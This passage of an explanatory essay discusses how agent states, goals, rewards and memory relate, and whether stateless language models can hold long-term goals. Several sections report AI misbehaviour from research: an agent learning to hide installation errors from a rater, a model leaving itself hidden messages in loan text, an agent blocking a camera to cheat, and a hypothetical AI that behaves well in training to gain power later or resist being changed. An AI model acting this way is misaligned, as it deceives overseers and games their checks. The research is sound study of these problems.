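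One example is a theoretical chemical system called an autogen. One process makes catalysts that help to produce one another, and a second builds a container from molecules. Either process alone would use up the conditions it needs and stop. When they run together, the container keeps the catalysts in one place, and the catalysts produce the material that rebuilds the container. The system can succeed or fail at continuing to exist, so it has a standard of success that no designer gave it.

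Hamidi and Deacon think explanations of reward must end here. An engineer gives an artificial agent its rewards. An animal's rewards may come from bodily needs, such as keeping its temperature stable, and those needs come from evolution. But evolution can begin only once there are things that maintain and copy themselves, so it can't explain how the first ones arose.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) gives another reason to want a boundary that doesn't depend on an observer. If a system needs an outside agent to separate it from its surroundings, that agent needs another to do the same for it, and so on without end. This is a problem for the view that drawing a boundary makes something an agent, but not for the weaker claim that we need a frame to judge whether something is an agent, because the system can exist without our judgement.

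Even if the autogen has a natural boundary, it is hard to apply the idea of a natural boundary to other cases. The plant robot doesn't repair itself, so on this view it has no such boundary and its goals come only from its owner. Hamidi and Deacon admit that they have not explained agency in animals with brains, but they consider their account a necessary first step. A boundary also doesn't determine how an animal divides up what it sees and remembers.

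### States that come from goals

Usually, a designer chooses an agent's states and then assigns rewards to them. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) reverses this order. The idea comes from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who argued that we group different objects together because they serve the same purpose, not because they are alike in themselves. To a thirsty person, anything that holds water and is easy to drink from can be a cup.

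Their definition has three steps:

1. An experience is a finite history.
2. A goal g is a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, as in Bowling and colleagues' account. A ≿ B means that distribution A is at least as good as distribution B.
3. If A ≿ B and B ≿ A, the goal treats A and B as equal, written A ∼ B. All the distributions that are equal to one another form one telic state, from the Greek *telos*, meaning an end or purpose.

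If H is the set of experiences and Δ(H) the set of distributions over them, the set of telic states is Δ(H)/∼. In a fixed environment, each policy produces one distribution over experiences and therefore belongs to one telic state.

Suppose you can walk to a park by six routes. If you only care about getting there, all six belong to the same telic state. If you also want coffee on the way, and only some of the routes pass a café, the routes split into two states.

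Telic states separate outcomes that differ in value, but they leave out other distinctions that an agent may need to reach the better ones. At a street corner, you have to know where you are, even if your goal ranks all the routes equally. In the maze, a sign that points left and a sign that points right are equally good starts to a run, so if the robot remembered only how good its experience had been, it wouldn't know which way to turn. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that an agent loses information when it acts on its estimated telic state, and that telic states need not be Markov.

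### Inferring goals from rats' choices

Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, applied the idea to an experiment with rats. Each rat sniffed an odour and then poked its nose into a well on the left or right for sugar water. One odour meant that only the left well would give a drink, another that only the right one would, and a third that either would. In each block of trials, one well gave a larger drink or gave it sooner. The rats received no signal when this changed.

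The researchers assumed that each rat's goal was to maximise a score:

g = β₁ · (large drinks − small drinks) + β₂ · (short delays − long delays) + β₃ · (right pokes − left pokes)

The weights β₁, β₂ and β₃ represent how much the rat cares about each difference. Two histories with the same number of trials and the same score count as the same state. For example, if β₁ = β₂ and β₃ = 0, a rat is in the same state after one large drink as after one quick drink.

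For each rat, the researchers found the weights that gave its behaviour the highest average score per trial, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. They did the same for simulated rats that smelled the same odours but chose wells at random. The real rats had significantly larger weights than the simulated rats for the size of the drink and the length of the delay, but not for the side. The real rats also scored higher with the fitted weights, but not with random weights.

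This is good evidence that the rats preferred larger and earlier drinks, which an ordinary reward-based theory would also predict, but weak evidence that they divide their experience into these states. The researchers chose the three differences in advance, and a different formula would have produced different states from the same behaviour. Random choice is also an easy alternative to beat.

Amir and colleagues also take the lists of observations and actions as given. A goal can't rank histories by their delays until something defines a short delay, so their approach still needs something like Turner's encodings. Amir and colleagues suggest that goals may shape observations too, and cite research on how motivation affects perception. But the goals would then have to rank experiences made of something more basic than the observations they shape.

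### Do goals and states depend on each other in a circle?

The definition of telic states starts with a goal, which ranks experiences made up of observations and actions. Because the goal can be defined without referring to telic states, this avoids the circularity that would arise if an agent's goals determined its states and the available states determined which goals it could have.

The telic states don't determine the goal either. Someone who wants to visit the café and someone who wants to avoid it divide the routes in the same way but rank them in opposite orders. Four telic states can be ranked in 24 orders, so 24 different goals would produce the same four states.

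An agent that has to choose its own goal risks circular reasoning, because it can't use its values to choose if those values depend on the goal it chooses. Giving it preferences about goals only raises the question of where those preferences come from. Amir and colleagues propose that an agent could instead judge a goal by the states that goal produces. At the start of a chess game, for example, the goal of checkmate gives a player little guidance, but the goal of controlling the centre divides positions in a way that helps the player plan a few moves ahead.

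*Learning telic-controllable state representations* (Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin, 2024) turns this proposal into an algorithm. The agent starts with a default policy and can change it only a limited amount at a time. Its states are telic-controllable if it can reach every one of them from the default policy through such changes. If a state is out of reach, the algorithm adds an intermediate state and ranks it between the agent's starting point and the distant state. In the paper's example, an agent moves at random along a line and wants to finish in one region and not in another. When the desired region moves further away, the algorithm adds an intermediate state from which the agent can reach it.

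The algorithm changes the goal as well as the states. An agent that cared only about reaching the park would now rather get halfway than stay at home. This may help it learn, but a designer who wanted the original goal would have to check that the agent didn't stop halfway.

Controllability also can't be the only test of a goal. An agent that regards all experiences as equally good has a single telic state, which it can never leave, so its states are perfectly controllable. Amir and colleagues therefore balance the effort of reaching states against how finely the states divide experience. But how much a finer division is worth depends on the agent's purpose, which has to come from outside the algorithm, perhaps from an animal's bodily needs or an owner's instructions.

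An agent that learned its goal and its states together would need to remember more than its current states. Suppose you stored each past walk only as "reached the park". If you later start to want coffee, you can't tell which walks passed the café. You could tell if you had also recorded the streets you took, but your goal at the time gave you no reason to record them.

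## What training can teach an agent with a limited view

Even if some policy would achieve a goal, training may produce an agent that pursues something else. Training changes an agent only through the rewards it receives in the situations it meets. If pursuing either of two goals would earn the same rewards in all those situations, the rewards do not favour one goal over the other. Training also cannot make a policy respond to a difference that the agent's state does not record.

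Suppose the plant robot gets a better camera, which can tell dry soil from wet. Its owner also hangs a moisture alarm above the pot, with a red light that comes on when the soil is dry. Each hour, the robot earns 1 if it waters dry soil or leaves wet soil alone. Its state records the soil and the light, so there are four possible states and 16 deterministic policies. But the alarm works perfectly during training, so the robot only ever meets two of the four states. Four policies earn the full reward:

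| Rule | Dry soil, light on | Wet soil, light off | Wet soil, light on | Dry soil, light off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water if the soil is dry | Water | Wait | Wait | Water |
| Water if the light is on | Water | Wait | Water | Wait |
| Water if both are true | Water | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| Water if either is true | Water | Wait | Water | Water |

If the alarm later jams with its light on, a robot that learned to follow the light will flood the plant. The owner could prevent this by jamming the alarm on some training days, so that the robot trains on wet soil with the light on. This wouldn't help a robot with the old camera, whose state contains only the light. When the light is on, that robot has to do the same thing whether the soil is dry or wet, and it will learn whichever action is right more often.

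When several motives would earn an agent the same reward in training, something other than reward must determine which one it develops. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes this argument about advanced AI systems. An AI that wants reward, an AI that wants power later and performs well in order to be deployed, and an AI with a mix of narrower drives could all earn the maximum reward in training. Which of them emerges then depends on what the essay calls implicit priors, such as habits from earlier training or a tendency of learning to favour motives that are simple or need little reasoning. These priors favour different motives, and the essay leaves open which prior is strongest. The answer matters because, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses, systems that behave identically in training can behave very differently afterwards if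 their motives differ.

Training can change behaviour that the reward ignores. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) describes training a language-model agent that can act before it has received all of its input. The reward took no account of when the agent acted early, and this timing drifted from one round of training to the next. The reward also favoured brevity on every task, so the agent learned to explore too little on tasks that require a long chain of steps. To solve this, the developers used a different reward for each type of task.

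### Rewards that suit a limited agent

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argued in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that an agent with limited planning or memory often serves its designer's goal better when its reward differs from that goal. They kept the two separate and searched for the internal reward that made the agent do best by the designer's standard.

In their first two experiments, a simulated bird looks for worms on a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors. There is always one worm, at the end of a corridor. When the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The internal reward is a weighted sum of two parts, one for having just eaten and one for doing something the bird hasn't done lately. The second part is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the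 same action in the same state, so it is 0.5 after two steps and 0.95 after 20.

In the first experiment, the bird sees everything but can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The worm is never more than eight steps away, so with a planning depth of eight, the designer's own reward works perfectly. With a depth of zero, the bird moves at random whatever its reward. At depths in between, the tuned reward helps a great deal, in some cases at least as much as two more steps of planning would.

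In the second experiment, the bird can plan as far ahead as it likes, but it can't see the worm until it reaches it. It also treats its current observation as a Markov state, so its model of the world doesn't include which corridors it has just checked. Sorg and colleagues compared four birds over 200,000 steps, averaged over 200 trials:

| Bird | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 6.0 |
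| Has the designer's own reward | 0.0086 |
| Has the tuned reward | 74.5 |
| Keeps track of where the worm could be | 115.3 |

With the designer's own reward, the bird eats about one worm in 116,000 steps, far fewer than it would by moving at random. It probably keeps returning to a corridor where it once found a worm, because each failure lowers its expectations only slightly and its state doesn't show that the corridor must still be empty. The tuned reward weights novelty at 0.989 and eating at only 0.147. The resulting bird mostly wants variety, but it serves the designer's goal much better than one that wants only worms.

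However, the tuned reward both changes what the bird wants and brings in memory that the bird's model of the world lacks, because calculating c requires a record of when the bird last took each action in each place. Part of the improvement must come from this memory.

A third experiment avoids most of this difficulty. The grid has a dark room in the middle, covering two cells that the bird can't tell apart. With the designer's reward, the bird keeps going in and coming out on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other side. It eats 13.8 worms per 1,000 steps. The tuned reward penalises being in places where the bird's predictions have recently been wrong, so the bird learns to take the longer route around the room and eats 89.5. The best possible result for a bird that avoids the room is 90.3. A reward tuned for a different grid, with a strong fan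 in place of the dark room, works just as well here.

The researchers built these grids to bring out particular limitations, though a tuned reward also helped in a standard test where an agent swings a jointed arm. Searching for a good reward also requires a designer who can measure success directly, in this case by counting worms. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's. If so, the best reward for an agent depends on its state, and may stop being the best when the state improves. For example, a bird rewarded for variety might still pass up some worms after it became able to see them all.

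### When a reward teaches an agent what to remember

A designer can give the agent a neural network with memory and let training determine what it stores. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, studied when this works. They trained five kinds of network with memory and one without memory, and ran each with and without a bonus for seeing something new during the current attempt.

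One task closely resembles the maze with the sign. The agent has to find a cue near the start and use it much later to choose between two arms of a junction. It sees only a three-by-three view, so it has to look for the cue. Without the bonus, three of the networks with memory did no better than chance. With one version of the bonus, they chose correctly 91 to 98 per cent of the time. These networks could store the cue all along, but without the bonus they had not learned to look for it. Once an agent has seen the cue, it learns to remember it from the reward at the junction, because the same turn is rewarded after one cue and not after the other.

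In another task, an agent must follow an invisible path across a grid to a visible goal. A step off the path resets the agent's position, but the path stays the same for the rest of the attempt, so the agent has to find it by trial and error and remember it. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, whatever the agent remembers. As in the cookie domain, a reward machine with a single state can produce this reward without storing anything about the path.

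Malegaonkar and colleagues varied the reward in this task while keeping everything else the same. The table gives the success rates of the five networks with memory, without the bonus:

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 for reaching the goal | 14–20% |
| An extra 0.1 for each step forward along the path | 26–75% |
| Small extra rewards, equally frequent, for re-entering known cells | 2–7% |
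| A small penalty for each step off the path | 0% |

Frequent rewards helped only when they depended on what the agent needed to remember. The penalty for stepping off the path doesn't change which policy is best, because an agent that has learned the path never steps off it. But an agent can learn the path only by making mistakes, and with the penalty, every network learned to stay on known safe cells until time ran out.

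The bonus for novelty helped some of the networks overcome the penalty. Two recent designs, RetNet and GatedDeltaNet, reached 55 to 59 per cent, while two older ones, GRU and LSTM, reached only 13 to 17 per cent. The network without memory stayed at or near zero. The recent designs aren't better at remembering in general, though. When the task was to repeat ten symbols in reverse order, GRU and LSTM succeeded about 90 per cent of the time and RetNet never did. The bonus made almost no difference in that task, where the agents receive all the symbols whatever they do.

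The study shows that an agent may fail to acquire a memory that it has room for and would benefit from. It used one learning algorithm and measured only how well the agents did, so it doesn't establish what the networks stored.

### When the evaluator and the agent see different things

A program calculated the rewards in all these experiments. If a person judges the agent instead, the result also depends on what that person sees and remembers. Bowling and colleagues' objective goals allow for the person and the agent observing different things, since these goals are based on a designer's observations rather than the agent's.

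An evaluator may remember things that the agent's state doesn't record. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) considers an evaluator who watches a whole run and gives it a single score. In one task, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends in a treasure zone, but only if it has already collected a key from another zone. The agent's state contains only its position, so it doesn't record whether the agent has the key.

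As with the plant owner's goal, no reward that depends only on the current state can explain the scores. The agent scores 0 for only visiting the key and 0 for spending 40 steps at the treasure without the key, but it scores 40 for visiting the key and spending 40 steps at the treasure.

Early and colleagues trained a neural network to predict a reward for each step, so that the predictions added up to the score for the run. The network carried two numbers forward from step to step, and training determined what they recorded. Its average squared error in predicting the total score was 0.39, compared with 7.76 for a network without memory. When the researchers plotted the two numbers for each step, the steps before the agent collected the key clustered separately from the steps after.

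They then used this network to train new agents, giving each agent both the predicted rewards and the two numbers. The agents needed the numbers, since an agent that received the true rewards but knew only its position did badly. The designer could therefore use the scores to learn what the evaluator was tracking, then add it to the agent's state. The scores came from a formula, and people may be less consistent. But when the researchers swapped some of the scores at random, on all but one of their measures they had to swap at least 30 per cent before the network did as badly as the one without memory.

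An evaluator who sees less than the agent causes a more serious problem. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models. People compare examples of the system's behaviour, and training then favours the kind they prefer. If they see only part of what happened, training favours whatever looks best to them.

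In their main example, an AI agent is asked to install software called CUDA on a user's computer, and a rater sees only the log. The agent can add an instruction that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

To see how this affects training, suppose the installation succeeds half the time. Let success be worth 3, an openly reported failure −1, a hidden failure −3 and not trying 0. If the agent tries openly, the average value is ½ · 3 + ½ · (−1) = 1. If it hides errors, the average is ½ · 3 + ½ · (−3) = 0. But when the rater sees no mention of CUDA, and believes with probability p that the agent has hidden a failure, the rater values the run at −3p. Hiding errors therefore appears to be worth

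½ · 3 + ½ · (−3p) = 1.5 − 1.5p

This value is more than 1 whenever p is below ⅓. A rater who puts the chance of a hidden failure at 10 per cent values this policy at 1.35, so training teaches the agent to hide its errors. In simulations with an artificial rater, Lang and colleagues found that the agent switched between hiding errors and installing openly exactly where their theory predicted.

A rater can also be too suspicious. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log, so the rater tends to assume that the agent did nothing. The agent then learns to produce long logs, which the rater dislikes but finds reassuring.

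Lang and colleagues compare a policy that is best according to the ratings but not in fact with one that is best in fact but not according to the ratings. They prove that if each situation always looks the same to the rater, the first policy must have at least one of two faults relative to the second. One is deceptive inflation, where the policy makes the rater overestimate its results by more on average. The other is overjustification, where it sacrifices real value to make the rater underestimate its results by less. Neither definition requires the agent to represent the rater's beliefs or intend to mislead anyone.

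A designer who knows what the rater saw and believed could try to correct for it. Doing so led to the best policy in three of four simulated cases where ordinary training had failed, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of these successes to luck. Sometimes the ratings don't contain enough information for this correction. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent tried to hide errors. The rater's observations merge these two successes into one state, so the designer can't tell from the ratings whether the rater would value them differently.

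### How far ahead training reaches

Training usually consists of separate episodes, and an action gets credit only for rewards that come later in the same episode. Discounting makes those rewards count for less the longer they come after the action.

Suppose overwatering the plant gains the robot 1 point today, because the soil looks moist, but loses it 10 points a week later, when the roots rot. With one action a day and γ = 0.9, the later loss counts as 10 · 0.9⁷ ≈ 4.8, so training discourages overwatering. With γ = 0.7, it counts as only 0.8, so training encourages overwatering. If each episode lasts a single day, training encourages overwatering whatever γ is.

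This can be useful if the designer worries about long-term schemes more than about long-term mistakes. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to train agents one step at a time. Instead of a discounted sum of rewards, the agent maximises only

r(now) + approval(now)

where "approval" is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful. Farquhar and colleagues prove that training then gives the agent no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to win approval for its current action, perhaps by misleading the overseer.

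They tested this with language models of the time on two tasks of two steps each. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivially easy tests. With one-step training, it scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs, as measured by separate tests.

In the other task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers had set up the task so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. After ordinary training, the model avoided mentioning nationality but described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. It then used the tone to decide, having learned to leave itself a message, like the robot with the chalk. One-step training gave the rewriting step no credit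 for the later decision, and the model didn't learn to do this.

A third test used a grid where an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees this happen, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in. Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using data released with the original work, that the agent cheated in 91.5 per cent of runs after ordinary training and in none after one-step training with perfect approval. Heath also replaced the perfect approval with a learned estimate. The best of these agents never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under perfect approval. Its training was very short, so it may not have learned enough.

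The overseer must not base approval on what actually happens later. When Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval in the loan task by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision, the hidden messages returned. The method also prevents an agent from learning good long-term strategies that the overseer fails to recognise.

### Why short horizons don't guarantee short-range goals

It is harder than it seems to stop training from rewarding long-term effects. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed this with an agent that plays a game against its own past. At each step, the agent either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on its previous action too:

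| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns ½ more than cooperating at the current step, but an agent that always defects gets −½ per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. With a discount factor of 0, only the current reward should matter, and an agent trained with a simple learning method learned to defect.

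The result changed when many agents learned in parallel and copies of the best performers regularly replaced the worst, which is a common way to improve training. Agents that cooperated were more likely to have cooperated at the previous step, so they tended to earn higher rewards and were copied more often. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each agent's own learning did not take the future into account, but the selection between agents favoured those whose past actions had helped them.

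Even without this selection, Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs, because its estimates depend on its recent actions. When the agent starts to defect regularly, most of its defections follow other defections and earn −½. Its estimate for defecting then drops below its estimate for cooperating, and it goes back to cooperating.

Krueger and colleagues moved the agents between copies of the environment, so that an agent rarely benefited from its own earlier actions. This removed most of the cooperation. The same method did not work well in a simulated news service, where selection between recommendation systems had made users' interests change faster and further.

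Long-range behaviour can also appear when training does not reward it. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models learn to predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, yet write coherent paragraphs. They also say that their method only removes an incentive. If developers have given a model a lasting character in some other way, it may still carry out plans that its training never encouraged.

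Training an agent on long episodes doesn't guarantee that it will develop long-range goals. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an AI that cares only about the return on its current action would typically behave just like one that cares about reward over the whole episode.

Suppose one plant-watering robot wants a good score today and another wants the plant to flower next spring. If they train in one-day episodes and the right amount of water serves both goals, they earn the same rewards, so training doesn't favour either. Training can favour the first robot only if the goals sometimes conflict, for example on days when overwatering would earn an extra point. Even then, the second robot could keep its goal if it understood how training worked and overwatered on those days to avoid being changed.

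## Whether a stateless language model can have a long-term goal

Suppose the plant owner connects her robot to a language model. Every hour, a program sends the model her instructions and a description of the latest picture. The model outputs "water" or "wait", the robot carries out the command, and the model keeps no record of the exchange. Such a system may seem unable to have a long-term goal, such as getting the plant to flower next spring, because the model doesn't change from one hour to the next.

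### What a model keeps and what it discards

A language model takes a text, divided into tokens, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. In symbols, the bare model is a function

p(next token) = F(x; θ)

Here x is the text so far and θ stands for the weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. The weights stay fixed while people use the model. The text x must fit in the context window, the stretch of text the model can use to produce the next token. If the model receives the same text twice, it gives the same probabilities, apart from tiny rounding differences, though the program may pick a different token from them.

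*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how this works inside a transformer, the usual kind of language model. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, which passes through a series of layers. Attention layers bring in information from earlier positions in the text. Each attention layer computes a "key" for every position, which indicates what kind of information is there, and a "value", which contains the information. Later positions draw most on the values whose keys are most relevant to them. By the 101st token, Llama 3 70B has 64,000 of these links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. The computer usually caches the keys and values to avoid recomputing them for every new token.

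| What there is | How long it lasts | Does it change during use? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Until developers train or replace the model | No |
| Text in the context window | Until a program removes it or the conversation ends | Yes, with every token |
| Internal calculations, including the cache | Until the computer discards them, but it can rebuild them from the text | Yes |
| Notes and files | As long as someone stores them | Yes, but they affect the model only when a program puts them back into its text |

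A language model is stateless by itself, but the model and its transcript together form a system with a state. The transcript z is the agent state, and the model is the policy that maps it to a reply a. When the next message o arrives from a user or a tool, the new transcript z′ is z followed by a and o, which fits the general rule for updating an agent state, z′ = f(z, a, o). If the transcript outgrows the context window and a program drops the oldest part, the agent state becomes an observation window.

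Every fixed policy is stateless in this sense. The plant robot's old rule, "water when the counter reaches 23", also stored nothing from one hour to the next, since the counter stored the count.

But the transcript has to come from outside the model. The model can keep to the daily schedule if the owner's program includes a log of recent actions in the text it sends every hour, but if that text is always identical, the robot does no better than it did without memory.

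### The sceptical argument

The case against long-term goals has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A long-term goal requires something lasting that guides what the agent does.
2. Between calls, a language model keeps nothing that changes.
3. So a language model has no long-term goals.

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, give the sceptical view its best form, though their target is broader. They argue that people should stop treating language model agents, which combine a language model with things like memory and tools, as normal agents that can sustain coherent goals. Before we can say that something has goals, they think, we have to be able to tell it apart from its surroundings and recognise it as the same thing later. They start with the bare model and consider what each addition achieves:

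- A single call leaves only a question and an answer. This is too little to distinguish an agent from the model, the prompt or the situation the prompt describes.
- Including the earlier conversation makes the answers more consistent. But the continuity depends on whoever selects and edits the text, and a decision disappears if they leave it out.
- External memory is "just another form of context". Storing a note doesn't update the model, and its next answer may contradict the note.
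- Planning modules make the model write out its intermediate steps, but one contradictory token can ruin the whole plan.

They also consider the objection that the weights are a kind of memory. They accept that weights retain information, but reply that researchers can hardly tell where any particular memory is, and that slightly rewording the prompt can change what the model does with the information.

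These points suggest a stronger version of the second premise. The weights and the notes last between calls, but neither looks like a goal that belongs to one particular agent. The weights are the same for every user, and other people or programs control the notes.

### The goal, progress towards it, and new commitments

The three-step argument is invalid as it stands. Its first premise is that a long-term goal requires something that lasts, but its second is only that the model keeps nothing that changes. The model's weights last without changing, so they can meet that requirement even if the second premise is true. The sceptic could repair the argument by saying that a long-term goal requires something that changes, but that is hard to believe, because someone whose desire has stayed the same for forty years still has a long-term goal.

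An agent may still need changing state if it has to keep the goal itself, its progress towards the goal, or commitments it has made along the way.

Fixed weights can give a stateless model the same goal at every call. Suppose that whenever the model reads about a plant, its weights lead it to work out which action gives the best chance of flowers next spring. It doesn't have to remember that it had the same aim an hour ago. Each call takes a few seconds, but the model can choose an action for its effect months later. Since the same weights handle every call, later calls will tend to continue what earlier ones began.

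Progress does change, but an agent can often observe it directly. The model can see whether the plant has buds, and a model repairing a large program can run the program's tests at every call to see which ones still fail. The robot with the chalk similarly stored information in the world. If progress leaves no visible trace, as when the robot can't see whether it has already watered the plant today, the model needs a log.

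New commitments are harder because the model makes them after training, so its weights don't contain them, and there may be no sign of them in the world either. Suppose the plant would do equally well on the balcony or the windowsill, but each move requires its own treatment, repeated five days in a row, that leaves no visible trace. If the model picks a place at random each day, it has only a 1 in 16 chance of making the same choice on all five days. A note that reads "balcony" would solve this problem. Weights that always break the tie the same way would too, but they wouldn't contain a promise the model made to the owner last Tuesday to keep the plant away from her cat.

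The sceptic is therefore right only that, without a transcript or notes, a language model can't reliably keep a commitment unless its weights and the current state of the world would lead it to make the same commitment again.

The sensitivity to wording that Perrier and Bennett point out is a separate problem, and a more serious one for goals that come from the weights. If a small change in the text brings out a different goal, the model may abandon the plant even though its weights haven't changed. But weights can also carry a disposition into very different conversations. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then expressed anti-human views and gave violent or deceptive advice when asked about things unrelated to code, while versions trained on secure code did not. This bad character reappeared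 in separate conversations without any memory linking them. It isn't a long-term goal, but a long-term goal could reappear in the same way.

### Planning one token at a time

A model may also seem too short-sighted to plan if each forward pass, or run of the model, produces only one token. In *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, a dialogue from the time of GPT-4, habryka and dxu disagree about how much this matters.

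dxu suggests that an agent needs to represent a goal when it is easier to describe the outcome than to describe all the acceptable ways of getting there. A few rules of thumb are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe. In a complicated environment, there are too many possible paths for such rules, and an agent usually does better if it starts from the outcome and searches for actions that lead to it.

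habryka doubts that language models learn to do this from predicting text. In this kind of training, the program always supplies the real text so far, whatever the model has just predicted. The model therefore gets no credit for choosing a token that would make later tokens easier to get right. For example, it might help to restate a long problem every few thousand tokens so that it never drops out of the context window, but the model will do this only if the people who wrote its training texts did. habryka describes such a model as a "1-token reasoner". An n-token reasoner would choose its first token partly for the effect on its nth.

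dxu replies that a brain can't do much in half a second either, and can't attend to its whole past at once. Its long-range reasoning must come from using the result of one step in the next. What matters is whether the short steps a model has learned can combine into long chains. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself games such as chess, learned from searches of 800 positions each, but the resulting network also improves the results of much larger searches. dxu thinks it very unlikely that a language model would learn a kind of reasoning that works for 2,048 tokens and then stops working.

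The two disagree about training, not about whether the model has a state. habryka accepts that text can carry reasoning about long-term goals from one token to the next, and that a little reinforcement learning might teach a model to restate its problem. In the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a model learned to leave itself hidden messages only when training gave the messages credit for their later effect, which fits habryka's view that such credit matters.

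habryka's argument also applies more to the tokens a model writes than to its internal calculations. Later positions in a text draw on earlier ones through attention, so training can favour an early calculation that helps with a later prediction. Beckmann and Butlin describe what researchers found when Claude had to add a line that rhymed with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." A pattern of internal activity that stands for "rabbit" had appeared before Claude wrote the first word of that line, and it influenced the words that led up to the rhyme. This is wanting in the representational sense, on the scale of one line of verse.

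The model can recover its plan without the cache. When a conversation moves to another computer, the new computer usually runs the same model over the transcript again. This recreates almost exactly the same internal activity, including the plan for "rabbit", although the word is not yet in the text. A different model might read the same half-finished line and plan to end it with "habit". A transcript can therefore preserve an unwritten plan, but only for a model with the same weights.

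### Does success at long tasks require wanting?

When Soares wrote *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), language models were bad at long tasks and showed little sign of wanting anything. Soares argued that these were nearly the same fact. A long task in the real world runs into obstacles that nobody can list in advance. An agent that turns to something new after each obstacle won't finish, so a successful agent has to keep returning to some target. Soares counts this as wanting "in the behaviorist sense", whatever is going on inside the agent.

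One of the essay's examples is a blender. We wouldn't normally say that it wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. It wouldn't need to remember any of this, as long as it could always see where the apples and the socket were. If wanting is reliable steering, the sceptic's first premise is true only in the weak sense that the steering has to continue, and a fixed policy can keep steering.

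Language models have since become much better at long tasks. If Soares is right, the systems that now complete them want more, in this sense, than those of 2023 did. But the range of obstacles a system can handle also matters. A chess program steers towards checkmate whatever moves its opponent makes, but does nothing if somebody knocks the board over. Its state contains only the position on the board, so it can't respond to anything else.

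Another difficulty is that the steering may belong to a larger system than the model. Suppose the owner's program asks the model every hour, "What should the robot do next to make the plant flower?" The model may deal cleverly with a broken hose and a dead pump. If the owner replaces "flower" with "stay small", the same model may work just as cleverly to stunt the plant. The whole system originally steered towards flowers, but that aim came from a sentence in the program. Many companies similarly pursue decades-long plans with employees who care only about this month's work.

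This doesn't refute Soares, who claims only that something in a successful system must act as if it wants things. But it limits what we can infer about the model alone. It also matters in practice, because an operator can change a sentence in a prompt much more easily than a goal in the weights. Soares thinks an AI's targets will probably not be exactly those its developers intended. Similarly, evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but they invented birth control.

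### What a capable policy must encode

Soares's argument is informal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents need world models*, prove a related result about what an agent must have learned if it can achieve many different long-term goals. They consider a policy that maps a history and a goal to an action. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the workshop, then eventually find an engineer", or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth n is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

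Suppose that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then anyone who can put goals to the agent and watch its choices can estimate every transition probability P in the environment, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 if the agent is perfect at goals up to depth 51, or if it is half as successful as possible at goals up to depth 101.

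The proof uses goals that offer two alternatives. Suppose we want to know how often a lever opens a gate. We tell the agent that it can succeed in either of two ways:

- It first steps left, then pulls the lever 100 times, and the gate opens at most k times.
- It first steps right, then pulls the lever 100 times, and the gate opens more than k times.

A perfect agent chooses whichever is more likely. If the gate opens 30 per cent of the time, the agent steps right for every k up to 29 and left for every k from 30 upwards. We can therefore find the probability from the k at which its first step changes, without looking inside the agent.

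Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the estimates still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. By contrast, an agent's choices may place no useful bounds on the transition probabilities if it is optimal only for goals about the next step.

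The theorem is about a policy, which can be a fixed function, so the knowledge needed for long-term goals can be stored in weights that never change. But the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses this knowledge to plan, as Richens and colleagues point out. It also doesn't show that the agent has a long-term goal of its own, since the person testing the agent supplies all the goals.

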